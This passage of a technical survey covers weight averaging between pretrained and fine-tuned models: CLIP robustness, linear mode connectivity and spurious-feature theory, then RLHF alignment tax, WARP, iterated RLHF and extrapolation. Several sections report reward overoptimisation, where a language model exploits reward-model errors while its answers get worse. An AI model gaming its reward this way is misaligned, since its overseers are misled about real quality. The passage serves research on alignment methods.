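When fine-tuning changes the encoder too, averaging weights only approximates averaging outputs. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) proves that the gap between the two shrinks with the square of the distance between the weights. If two networks are close enough, the reasons output ensembles work also apply to averaged weights.

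Wortsman and colleagues describe what they saw between the two networks in two observations. Write θ_α for the weights at mixing coefficient α. On ImageNet and each of the five shifts, every α satisfied

Acc(θ_α) ≥ (1 − α) × Acc(θ₀) + α × Acc(θ₁).

The right-hand side of the inequality is the accuracy of sending a random share α of the pictures to the fine-tuned model and the rest to the zero-shot model. For α = 0.1 on ImageNet, that gives 77.6%, while the averaged model scored 80.4%. On each test set, some α also did at least as well as the better of the two original models. This doesn't follow from the inequality, since a curve can stay above the straight line between two accuracies without rising above the higher one.

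The inequality resembles a property that Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues defined for pairs of equally good networks in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They measure the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between two networks. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the endpoints. They treat the networks as linearly connected if the barrier is below two percentage points.

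Frankle and colleagues found that the shared starting point usually has to be a partly trained network. They trained two copies of a network on the same pictures, but in a different random order and with different random alterations. When the copies started from the same random weights, the error on the line between their trained weights rose to the level of guessing in all but the smallest network. When they made the copies a little way into training, this rise in error disappeared. The shared training needed was 3% of the total for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Shorter training after the split doesn't explain the improvement, because on CIFAR-10 the result was the same when both copies trained for the full length.

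A pre-trained network is far past that stage. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports no barrier between two networks fine-tuned separately from the same pre-trained weights, on photographs, quick drawings and medical images. It suggests that the pre-trained weights guide training into one flat basin, a region of weights with low error, and conjectures that points between two solutions may lie nearer the basin's centre and so generalise better. In WiSE-FT, however, one endpoint is the pre-trained model itself, and the two models have learned from different data. The absence of a barrier is also only a precondition for improvement, since it explains why averaging does no harm but not why the average should be more accurate than both endpoints.

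### Is flatness the reason?

The conjecture about the basin's centre is part of the wider idea that models generalise better when small changes to their weights barely affect the error. Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAM-on-the-Curve*, tested a version of this idea on independently trained networks, which a straight line cannot connect without the error rising. They trained a curved path between two such networks so that the error stayed low on and around it. Under severe blur, the model at the path's midpoint was up to 6.1 points more accurate than the one at the midpoint of an ordinary low-error curve. Some models along the path also had a lower loss than the average of the endpoints.

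That supports a link between flatness and robustness, but the curve was trained, whereas WiSE-FT uses points on the straight line between the two models without further training. Ramé and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that flatness explains why averaging works under distribution shift. The mathematical bound behind the idea includes a term for the size of the shift, which flatness does not reduce. Averaging also does better on shifted data than sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks flat regions directly.

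### Can the endpoints lie too far apart?

Wang and colleagues motivate MERGETUNE by arguing that zero-shot CLIP and its fine-tuned versions can lie so far apart that error does not stay low along the straight line between them. Their evidence is that TIES and DARE perform poorly with prompt-tuned models such as CoOp. But both methods discard part of the change between the models, so their merged models do not lie on that line. The paper's picture of a high barrier between the two models is a conceptual sketch, not a measurement.

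There is a further reason for doubt in CoOp's case. Wang and colleagues merge the classifiers computed from CoOp's learned vectors, which is again the fixed-encoder case. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is convex in the classifier weights, so on any data the loss on the line between two classifiers cannot exceed the weighted average of the losses at the endpoints. Averaging the classifiers directly therefore cannot produce a loss barrier, though averaging the learned vectors before they pass through the text encoder could.

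Distance doesn't seem to have hurt plain averaging in their own experiments either. On the ImageNet shifts, averaging helped far more after fine-tuning the whole network than after training only the classifier, where it added 1.2 points. The clearest barrier in the vision results is between DINO's two LP-FT stages.

### A parabola as an illustration

A simple model shows how much depends on where the best mixture lies. It is an illustration, and real accuracy curves only resemble it. Suppose that on some test set the loss along the line is

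L(α) = c + k × (α − a*)²,

with k greater than zero. The loss is lowest at α = a*, and it depends only on the distance from a*. Two facts follow:

- Some mixture beats both endpoints exactly when a* lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a* is 1 or more, the fine-tuned model is the best choice on the line, and if a* is 0 or less, the zero-shot model is.
- The even average beats both endpoints exactly when a* lies between 1/4 and 3/4, because only then is 0.5 closer to a* than 0 and 1 are.

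The target and shifted distributions usually have different values of a*. Suppose a* is 0.65 for the target and 0.35 for the shifts, close to the best values for ImageNet and the average of its shifts in the WiSE-FT experiments. Under the parabola, any α between 0.3 and 0.7 then beats both endpoints on both distributions. Within that range, there is a trade-off only between 0.35 and 0.65, where raising α helps the target and hurts the shifts. In the actual experiment, the range that beat both endpoints on both distributions ran from about 0.4 to just under 0.8, so the parabola gives about the right width but places the range slightly too low.

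The same reasoning applies to patching. Suppose a* is 0 for the supported task and 1 for the new one. No mixture can beat the better endpoint on either task, but a small step away from an endpoint barely raises the loss on that endpoint's task. At α = 0.1, the loss on the supported task rises by 1% of its full increase, while the new task gets 19% of its full improvement. At α = 0.5, the figures are 25% and 75%. This is why a model can learn most of a new task while forgetting little, even when the supported task gains nothing from the new one.

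If a* is 0.9 on both distributions, the even average is worse than the fine-tuned model on both, and only an α between 0.8 and 1 is better. A poor result at 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that averaging is useless.

### What sets the best mixture

For an output ensemble with squared error, one can calculate a*. Let E₀ and E₁ be the mean squared errors of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, and let C be the mean product of their errors on the same example, which is large when they err together. The ensemble's error is

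L(α) = (1 − α)² × E₀ + α² × E₁ + 2α(1 − α) × C,

which is a parabola with its minimum at

a* = (E₀ − C) / (E₀ + E₁ − 2C).

The best α lies strictly between 0 and 1 exactly when C is smaller than both E₀ and E₁. With E₀ = 3, E₁ = 2 and C = 1, the best mixture is at α = 2/3, with an error of 1.67, lower than either model's. If C rises to 2.2, the best α moves to 1.33, so no mixture beats the fine-tuned model. A weak zero-shot model can therefore still help if its errors are only weakly correlated with the fine-tuned model's.

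Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give an account of where those errors come from. They study linear regression with more parameters than training examples. The pre-trained model fits one task, and fine-tuning then makes the smallest change to the weights that fits a second task's training data perfectly, including the random noise in its labels. With high probability, the averaged model's error on new data from the second task is approximately

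constant + B × (1 − α)² + V × α².

B measures the learnable difference between the tasks, and V measures the noise that fine-tuning memorises. Moving towards the fine-tuned weights reduces the error from B and increases the error from V, so the best share of fine-tuned weights is a* = B / (B + V). If B is 2 and V is 1, that share is 2/3. Leaving out the constant, the error is then 2 for the pre-trained model, 1 for the fine-tuned one, 0.75 for the even average and 0.67 for the best mixture. The even average beats both endpoints when the larger of B and V is less than three times the smaller.

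This explains how averaging can help on the target distribution, which Wortsman's group had found surprising. It also fits their experiments with few labelled images, where the best α rose with the number of images per class, as expected if more data makes memorised noise a smaller part of the error. On the original task, the added error grows roughly in proportion to α², so an even average adds about a quarter as much error as full fine-tuning.

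The theory fits the experiments less well when fine-tuning includes a penalty on distance from the pre-trained weights. At the penalty strength that best balances the two errors, Hao and colleagues' formula puts a* at exactly 1, so averaging should add nothing on the new task. But on ImageNet, no penalty strength matched WiSE-FT. In Hao and colleagues' own tests on three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, averaging still improved models trained with a penalty and early stopping. The gains were 0.07 to 0.29 points on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. Perhaps those penalties were not at the best strength, or perhaps large networks depart from the linear model in this case.

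*RoFt-Mol* (2025), a study of fine-tuning for models of molecules, suggests why a penalty and an average behave differently. When the training loss is quadratic, the penalised model is also a mixture of the pre-trained and fully fine-tuned weights, but each direction in weight space has its own mixing coefficient,

αᵢ = hᵢ / (hᵢ + δ).

Here hᵢ is how sharply the training loss curves in direction i, and δ is the strength of the penalty. With δ = 1, a direction with curvature 9 keeps 90% of its fine-tuning change and one with curvature 1/9 keeps 10%. The penalty therefore keeps more of the changes that matter most on the target data, while WiSE-FT scales every change equally. Some of the changes the penalty keeps may fit patterns that hold only in the target data. That could explain why the penalty did worse than WiSE-FT on the ImageNet shifts, though the experiments so far do not isolate this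 cause.

### Diverse spurious features

Besides label noise, errors can come from spurious features, which appear with a class in the training pictures but not elsewhere. A model can learn these even with unlimited training data. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that averaging helps because the two models rely on different spurious features.

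In their example, the training pictures show three classes: dogs with black fur on floors, cows with dotted fur on grass, and camels with brown fur on sand. One model learns to use shape and background, and another learns to use shape and fur. Both classify every training picture correctly. The test picture is a brown dog on grass.

| Score | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
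| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Suppose two models classify a photo of a brown dog on grass. One answers "cow" because of the grass, and the other answers "camel" because of the brown fur. Both also give "dog" a high score because of the animal's shape, so "dog" has the highest average score. This requires at least three classes. With only two, if both models score the wrong class higher, the average of their scores does too.

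Lin and colleagues sorted test pictures by which of the three WiSE-FT models (zero-shot, fine-tuned and averaged) classified them correctly. On every dataset, the averaged model got some pictures right that both originals got wrong, and the share of these pictures was larger on the shifted datasets. Pictures that both originals got right and the averaged model got wrong made up only about 0.5% of each dataset. The researchers subtracted this share from the first to allow for chance. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the remaining gain was larger than the averaged model's whole lead over the better original.

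Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction also suggested that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models use different features and that the averaged model uses more of them. The maps are weaker evidence than the counts because they cannot show whether a feature is spurious.

### The mathematics of the feature account

The formal version keeps the three classes and gives each model some reliable features and some spurious ones. In the training data, every feature points to the correct class. Under distribution shift, the reliable features still do, but each spurious feature has a probability p of pointing instead to a class drawn at random from the three. With very little noise, a model's score for a class is the number of its features that point to that class.

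Suppose two models each have two reliable and three spurious features, with none in common. If p is 0.9, a spurious feature points to any given wrong class with probability 0.3. A single model is certain to be wrong if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class. If two do and the third points to the other wrong class, the result is a tie. Counting all the cases and breaking ties at random gives an error rate of 13.5%. (Lin and colleagues' formula gives 8.1%, apparently because it counts too few of the ties.) The average of the two models has four reliable and six spurious features, so it can be wrong only if at least four spurious features point to the same wrong class. Its error rate is 2.7%.

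More generally, a model with n_v reliable and n_s spurious features has an accuracy under shift that increases with

t = [n_v + (1 − p) × n_s] / √n_s.

The same formula applies to an output ensemble of two models with no features in common, with their features added together. With p = 0.9, a model with 5 reliable and 20 spurious features has t = 1.57. Averaging its outputs with those of an equally good model raises t to 2.21. Averaging them with those of a model that has 20 spurious features and no reliable ones lowers t to 1.42, so the ensemble is worse than the first model alone.

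To test the theory, Lin and colleagues added 32 coloured patches to each picture of a handwritten digit and made the colours correlate with the digits in the training set. They trained two networks from different random weights and averaged their outputs. With p = 0.7, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% on shifted pictures, and the ensemble scored 78.6%. When there was only one coloured feature, both networks learned it and the ensemble gained little. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works when the data have the assumed structure, but it does not establish that photographs have that structure.

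The theory may also explain why averaging weights slightly outperforms averaging outputs. The model in the theory has two layers, one that selects features and one that turns them into scores. If both original models use a feature, averaging their weights strengthens it in both layers, so it counts four times as much as a feature that only one of them uses. When their outputs are averaged instead, it counts twice as much. The extra emphasis from averaging weights helps if the shared features are mostly reliable and hurts if they are mostly spurious. If the original models share no features, the two methods give the same predictions.

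### Overconfidence and BANG

Averaging works best when both models' scores are on a similar scale. In the example with five features per model, multiplying one model's scores by more than five makes a one-feature lead in that model outweigh all five features of the other. The average then almost always follows the model with the larger scores.

Lin and colleagues found this imbalance in WiSE-FT. Zero-shot CLIP's confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but the fine-tuned model was far too confident on shifted images. On ImageNet-A, it gave its chosen class an average probability of over 70% but was right 37% of the time. This need not conflict with the finding that the zero-shot classifier has larger margins under shift, because that finding came from models in which only the classifier had changed, while the overconfident model had its whole network fine-tuned.

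Their remedy, BANG (balanced averaging), makes the fine-tuned model less confident before averaging. It combines two known training techniques. Label smoothing replaces the target "100% lemon" with something like 80% lemon and spreads the rest over the other classes. Mixup trains on blends of two pictures with correspondingly blended labels. These are the results for ViT-B/16:

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Average of the five shifts |
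|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 36.7 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned with both techniques | 82.9 | 43.6 | 56.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
| BANG | 81.6 | 58.2 | 64.9 |

BANG improved on WiSE-FT by 1.9 points on the shifts, and more than half of that gain came from ImageNet-A. The two techniques also made the fine-tuned model more accurate, which alone could have explained the gain. Lin and colleagues therefore divided the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging, which lowers its confidence without new training. This nearly matched BANG, so most of the benefit seems to come from balancing the two models.

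### Averaging as a way to reduce variance

Another account treats the result of training as partly random. If someone repeats fine-tuning with a different order of pictures or a different learning rate, the new model will make somewhat different predictions, especially on unfamiliar data. For the average of M models from such runs, Ramé and colleagues derive

expected error = bias² + variance / M + covariance × (M − 1) / M + a distance term.

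Bias is the error that remains in the average prediction over all possible runs. Variance is how much a single run's predictions vary around that average, and covariance is how much two runs' predictions vary together. The distance term accounts for the difference between averaging weights and averaging outputs. If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.4, averaging two models reduces the combined contribution of variance and covariance from 1 to 0.7, and averaging twenty reduces it to 0.43. If all the models predict the same thing, the covariance equals the variance and averaging doesn't reduce this contribution.

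The formula separates two kinds of distribution shift. Averaging can reduce variance, which rises when the pictures look different but the same features still indicate the same classes. It does not reduce bias, which rises when the relation between features and classes changes. Ramé and colleagues confirmed the second case on a set of coloured digits, where averaging failed when the link between colour and label was reversed in the test data.

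They also confirmed that diversity helps only while the weights remain close enough to average. On pictures of household and office objects, averaging helped more when the models had a smaller share of their mistakes in common. But when the training settings were extreme, or the classifiers started from different random values, the averaged model could be worse than the models in it. On DomainBed, a benchmark where a model trains on several styles of picture and is tested on a new one, averaging 60 runs raised mean accuracy from 65.6% for a single model to 68.0%.

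This account suits model soups better than WiSE-FT because it assumes that all the models come from the same random procedure. A zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version come from different procedures and have different biases, which may partly cancel. The formula does not allow for this cancellation.

### Which explanations predict failures

Linear mode connectivity gives the most direct prediction, because one can measure the barrier between two models before relying on their average. It correctly rules out averaging networks trained from separate random weights. But the best model on a path without a barrier can still be one of the two originals, so the absence of a barrier does not predict that the average will be more accurate than both.

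The error formula and the feature theory both predict that averaging will fail when the zero-shot model adds little besides errors. The failure on Camelyon fits this prediction, since zero-shot CLIP performed at about chance level there. Camelyon also has only two classes, so the average has little chance of correcting images that both models get wrong. The failure on iWildCam reported in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* also fits, since zero-shot CLIP is weak on that dataset. In the same comparison, an even average improved every fine-tuning method on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong.

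Yet two other groups did obtain gains on iWildCam with a weak zero-shot model, so the zero-shot model's accuracy alone does not predict whether averaging will help. The overlap between the two models' errors might predict it, but measuring that overlap requires labelled images from the shifted distribution. The feature theory is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody can count the reliable and spurious features in a real network.

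The conjecture about the basin's centre and the finding about margins mostly fit successes after the fact. Neither predicts a model or dataset for which averaging should fail. The overconfidence account has better support because it led to a change in training that improved results.

Without distribution shift, the feature theory, which assumes unlimited training data, predicts almost no gain from averaging, while the theory of memorised noise does predict a gain. With the largest CLIP model, the equal-weight average beat the fine-tuned model by a small margin on ImageNet and by a much larger one on the shifted datasets. Memorised noise could explain the small gain, and diverse features could explain much of the larger one, but no experiment has yet measured both contributions in the same model.

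## Language models trained on human preferences: averaging with the earlier model

The averaging formula needs only two versions of the same network, so it also works for a language model before and after RLHF. The earlier version is usually the SFT model. Both versions have the same output layer, which scores each possible next word or word piece, so neither needs a classifier added before averaging.

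| Role | CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | Language model after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model (α = 0) | Zero-shot CLIP | The model after SFT |
| Later model (α = 1) | Fine-tuned CLIP | The model after RLHF |
| What the training improves | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Reward, a prediction of how much people will like an answer |
| What averaging should protect | Accuracy on unusual pictures of the same classes | Other abilities, such as translation |

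The match with the vision case is imperfect, partly because the abilities to protect are different tasks from the one the model is fine-tuned on. The realistic goal is therefore to preserve those abilities, as with unrelated tasks in the patching experiments.

Second, the earlier model is often poor at the behaviour that RLHF trains. Zero-shot CLIP already did well on ImageNet, but an SFT model can be far behind its aligned version. *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a GPT-4 judge preferred an SFT model's answers to reference answers 4.7% of the time. Training on human-style preferences raised that to 14.7%. An earlier model this far behind can add little to the later model's main skill, so one would expect the averaged model's reward to lie between those of the two models.

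Reward is also a less reliable measure than accuracy, because a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes without giving better answers.

### Measuring the alignment tax

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the closest counterpart to the WiSE-FT experiments. It shares several authors with the paper on diverse spurious features. The team started with OpenLLaMA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model with public pre-training data, and produced the earlier model by SFT on a collection of ChatGPT conversations. For RLHF, they ran ten rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the language model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best answer to each prompt, and the language model was trained on the selected answers.

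They also tested reading comprehension, common-sense questions and French-to-English translation during training. As reward rose from about 5 to nearly 7, the reading score fell from roughly 17 to 11 out of 100, and the translation score (BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation) fell sharply, from roughly 30 to 5. Common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell, but it stayed within about one percentage point throughout, so it showed almost no alignment tax. The model was weak to begin with, as its reading scores show.

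Lin and colleagues then compared averaging with other ways to limit the damage:

- stopping RLHF after two, four, six or eight rounds;
- penalising the distance between the current weights and the SFT weights, measured in two ways;
- LoRA, which trains only small added matrices;
- distillation from the SFT model.

Averaging and all of these other methods recovered some of the lost abilities but also lowered the reward. At the same reward, averaging kept more of those abilities than nearly all the other methods.

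Averaging outperforms early stopping and distance penalties here, which the patching experiments would not have suggested, because it only matched them there.

Experience replay, which mixes pre-training text into RLHF, was a stronger competitor. Lin and colleagues tried between a quarter and four times as much replayed text as alignment data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but, despite using extra data, worse on common sense and translation. They suggest that the replayed sample was too small to cover everything the model had learned. Even the largest sample, about 1.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), was around 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens used for pre-training.

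They also tested the usual safeguard in RLHF, a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, a larger penalty reduced forgetting, but averaging gave a much better trade-off. Training collapsed when the penalty's weight was below 0.05.

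Averaging also gave a good trade-off for Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. A paper from a second group, *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, likewise finds that interpolating between SFT and RLHF weights reduces the tax "at the cost of alignment reward". It proposes merging during training instead, combining the RLHF update at every step with the change in weights that SFT had made to the pre-trained model. In tests on Qwen and LLaMA models with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters, this method gave higher reward and a lower tax.

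However, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* reports that some averaged models are more accurate than both the model before alignment and the model after it.

### Does an α of 0.2 mean 20% or 80%?

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment performance. As in this report, their α is the aligned model's share of the average. Taken literally, their claim implies that averaging 80% SFT with 20% RLHF would keep all the reward that RLHF had added.

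Their results suggest the opposite. In the 2024 version of the paper by Lin and colleagues, the plots for α between 0.2 and 0.4 show rewards of about 6.6 to 7.0, the top of the range, whereas a model close to the SFT end should score not far above 5. The results for Zephyr-7B-β are consistent with this. Setting α to 0.2 raised its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, but a model with 80% SFT weights should have recovered much more, since the curve for the full range of mixtures goes up to about 42.

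The recommended 0.2 is therefore almost certainly the SFT model's share, which makes α = 0.8 in the notation used here. That is far less surprising than α = 0.2 would be. If the parabola from the previous section applies, and the best α is 0 for the old abilities and 1 for reward, then at α = 0.8 the model loses 4% of its reward gain and recovers 36% of the ability it lost. A reward loss that small would be hard to see on a plot. An even average, which worked as a default for CLIP, would lose a quarter of the reward gain.

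The paper uses GPT-4 as a judge in one comparison, which tests only a variant that fits separate mixing coefficients for three groups of layers. This variant raised Zephyr-7B-β's win rate from 8.1% to 9.3%.

### Why similar tasks should gain more

Lin and colleagues extended the theory of diverse features from one task to two. One model has learned task A and the other task B. Each model uses n features, n_o of which they share, and each feature fails with probability p, like the spurious features in the original theory. They define the gain ξ as the averaged model's accuracy minus the specialist's, averaged over the two tasks.

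If the tasks have exactly the same classes, the gain is

ξ = F(√2 × (1 − p) × n / √(n + n_o)) − F((1 − p) × √n),

where F is accuracy as an increasing function of the quantity in brackets. If the tasks have no classes in common, ξ is zero.

With n = 20 and p = 0.9, the quantity in brackets is 0.45 for each specialist. For the averaged model, it is 0.63 if the specialists share no features, 0.52 if they share ten, and 0.45 if they share all twenty. Averaging therefore helps most when two models solve similar tasks using different features. If the tasks have no classes in common, the model for task B has learned nothing about the classes in task A, so its features add nothing to those classes' scores.

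For alignment, this formula predicts that the averaged model will improve little on the originals, because pleasing a reader and translating French have little in common. This fits the experiments, which did not show the large gains that CLIP showed on sketches. But the formula also predicts that, for unrelated tasks, the averaged model should translate as well as the SFT model and earn as much reward as the RLHF model, which the experiments contradict.

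The proof rules out interference by assuming that features for different classes are orthogonal and that the model chooses only among the classes of the current task. A real language model uses the same weights and vocabulary for every task. The proposition can therefore suggest where averaging might help, but it cannot explain why reward falls as old abilities return.

Lin and colleagues also used it to predict that averaging would help most in a network's early layers. They argued that tasks have more in common there, since a better representation of words would help with almost any task. To test this, they divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time, keeping the RLHF weights in the other two. Averaging only layers 1 to 8 improved both reading comprehension and reward. The effect also appeared after DPO and PPO.

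This is the best evidence in their work that some averaging can help on both sides at once. It is weaker evidence for the theory, which describes a network with a single layer of features and compares only identical and completely separate sets of classes. The experiment did not measure whether early layers share more features between these tasks.

### Interpolation inside the training loop

WiSE-FT averages once, after training. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, made averaging part of RLHF itself. (Alexandre Ramé also led the work on averaging and variance in the previous section.) RLHF with a KL penalty maximises

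reward − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty limits forgetting but also holds back the reward. WARP, short for weight averaged rewarded policies, tries to improve this trade-off by averaging in three places.

During training, the penalty compares the model with an exponential moving average of its own weights instead of the fixed SFT model. This average starts at the SFT weights and slowly follows the model, so the constraint gradually loosens. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) supports the general idea with a related method, which interpolates between the current and initial models to set the target of its KL penalty but does not interpolate the finished model's weights. Across three datasets, it reached higher reward at lower KL than methods with a fixed initial target.

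WARP then merges two or more models that have gone through RLHF separately from the same start. Their task vectors are nearly at right angles. An ordinary average of two such vectors of equal length is only 71% as long as either, so the merged model ends up closer to the start than either original model. WARP instead uses spherical interpolation, which keeps the full length. This gave higher reward than ordinary averaging, but also slightly higher KL.

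The last step, taken from WiSE-FT, interpolates between the weights from before the RLHF round and those of the merged model. Ramé and colleagues tested this on Gemma 7B, an open Google model, and found that lowering α, the merged model's share, reduced KL proportionally more than reward.

A rough calculation shows why one might expect this. When two models are close, the KL divergence between them grows with the square of the distance between their weights, while reward changes roughly in proportion to the distance. At α = 0.3, the averaged model would then have 9% of the fully trained model's KL and 30% of its reward gain, and at α = 0.5 it would have 25% and 50%.

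That argument alone would not make interpolation better than stopping RLHF early, since a model early in training also has low KL. However, the interpolated models also had higher reward than the training runs did at the same KL. Longer training improved the results even at low KL, provided that α was smaller afterwards. Similarly, on ImageNet, finishing fine-tuning and then moving the weights back toward the zero-shot model worked better than stopping early. The comparison with the RLHF training runs favours WARP in one respect, because its curves combine at least two full runs.

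KL is a convenient but indirect measure of forgetting. A model can change its tone in every answer, which raises KL, and still translate French well. Ramé and colleagues also point out that their reward model is accurate only near the SFT model and that a language model can exploit it further away. The reward–KL curves are therefore better evidence about the trade-off that RLHF optimises than about the model's abilities.

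WARP repeats the whole procedure, starting each new round from the interpolated model at α = 0.3. Ramé and colleagues compared the WARP model's answers side by side with those of two other open models. A positive score means the WARP model's answers were better, and the maximum score is 1.5.

| Model | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's own release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
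| One RLHF run with the moving-average penalty | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The largest improvement came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. The third-round model also scored higher than Gemma 7B 1.1 on six standard tests. It scored 66.8% against 55.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 57.6% against 56.4% on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. These tests measure abilities directly, but the two models were trained differently, so the scores do not isolate the effect of interpolation.

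### When the later model has learned the wrong thing

WARP used interpolation to pick a good starting point for the next round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested that use under harsher conditions. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new preferences on the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model and run RLHF again. They do this to correct overoptimisation, in which the language model's reward keeps rising while its answers get worse.

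Detecting this requires a separate score, so Wolf and colleagues used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained the language model, Pythia-410m, against a much smaller reward model with 70 million parameters, which had learned from the larger one's choices. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the language model had moved far enough from the SFT model.

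They ran four rounds, most configurations with eight random seeds, and compared three starting points for each new round:

- **The SFT model.** This discards the previous round's training of the language model but keeps the preferences collected. It was the most reliable choice.
- **The previous round's final model.** This failed to recover after overoptimising again in the second round. Its mean gold reward did not exceed zero in the third or fourth.
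- **An interpolated model**, between the previous round's starting and final weights. It improved from round to round but did not catch up with restarting from SFT.

Interpolation therefore reduced the damage, but random seeds with severe overoptimisation did not recover even after averaging. This is partly because each round adds α times the change from that round's training to the starting point, which keeps moving away from the SFT model and retains some of the earlier mistakes.

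Interpolation improved considerably with a larger reward model of 160 million parameters. Wolf and colleagues suggest that better reward models make the intermediate language models safer to average. They also think interpolation might match or overtake restarting from SFT after more rounds, but four rounds were not enough to show it.

The results probably differ from WARP's partly because the models drifted by different amounts. WARP used a large reward model, a penalty with β = 0.1 and several merged runs, while Wolf and colleagues used tiny reward models, β = 0.0001 and a single run per round. (The β values are only loosely comparable because the rewards have different scales.) Fine-tuning CLIP on correct ImageNet labels may make it too narrow, but RLHF sometimes rewards wrong answers, which makes the later model less useful for averaging.

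### Going past the aligned model

On ImageNet, moving the fine-tuned weights part of the way back toward the zero-shot weights improved performance on the fine-tuning task itself. Zheng and colleagues looked for the same effect in alignment and did not find it. When they interpolated between SFT models and the same models after DPO or RLHF, the interpolated model's reward usually fell between those of the two original models.

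They then went the other way, with α above 1. Write θ₀ for the SFT weights and θ₁ for the aligned ones. The extrapolated model is

θ = θ₁ + (α − 1) × (θ₁ − θ₀),

which continues in the direction of alignment training without any further training. If a weight went from 2.0 to 2.4, an α of 1.5 takes it to 2.6. This is the usual formula with α outside its normal range, just as subtracting a task vector corresponds to an α below zero. Zheng and colleagues call the method ExPO.

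They tried α from 1.1 to 1.5 on twelve public models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, and chose the value using a reward model that had played no part in training them. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as judge, by 0.3 to 4.5 points after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. For these models, the parabola for the alignment score peaked at an α above 1, so no ordinary average could beat the aligned model on that score. This agrees with the loss of reward that Lin and colleagues saw.

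One explanation is that alignment training stops too soon. The KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and if the score is still rising when training ends, another step in the same direction raises it further. To a first approximation, the improvement is (α − 1) times the slope of the score in that direction. Zheng and colleagues tested this by training one SFT model with DPO on different amounts of preference data. Before DPO, the SFT model had a corrected win rate of 8.7%.

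| Share of the preference data | Win rate after DPO (%) | After extrapolation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 20.2 |

The extrapolated model trained on a fifth of the data beat the model trained on all of it. Unfinished training cannot fully explain the benefit of extrapolation, because the model trained on 40% of the data gained only 2 points from it. The benefit also depends on the direction of the change in weights, as well as its length.

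Extrapolation also amplifies whatever else the model learned, which Zheng and colleagues warn includes a tendency to write longer answers. For InternLM2-20B, the win rate rose by 10.1 points before correcting for length, but only 2.4 points after. Some of the apparent gain beyond α = 1 therefore comes from the judge favoring longer answers.

The average score on six tests of common sense, mathematics, truthfulness and knowledge rose slightly overall, although moving further from the SFT model might be expected to increase the alignment tax. The tests did not include translation, where Lin and colleagues found the largest losses, and common sense had hardly suffered in their experiments.

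Both papers improved the win rate of Zephyr-7B-β, although they moved its weights in opposite directions. Moving back towards SFT, with separate coefficients for groups of layers, raised it from 8.1% to 9.3%, and extrapolating away from SFT raised it from 10.2% to 11.1%. Both gains are smaller than the 2.1-point gap between the two papers' scores for the unmodified model, so neither is much evidence of where this model's best α lies. The evidence for an optimum beyond 1 is the consistent improvement across twelve models and the larger gains among them.

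The best α also depends on how far RLHF has gone. A model that stopped early, such as one trained on a fifth of the preference data, can gain from a further step. If a model has overoptimised, as in the first round of the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the reward from its own reward model may keep rising with α after the quality of its answers has peaked.

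## Instruction-tuned and reasoning models: calibration, diversity and safety

Besides making a language model worse at translation, training it to be an assistant can make it overconfident in its answers or prone to repeating one solution. Later fine-tuning can also make it more likely to help with harmful requests. Three groups tested whether averaging fixes these problems, each with a different pair of models. One averaged a base model, which had only been pre-trained, with its released chat version. Another averaged an early and a late checkpoint (saved copies of the weights) from the same training run. The third averaged a safety-trained model with a copy fine-tuned for one task.

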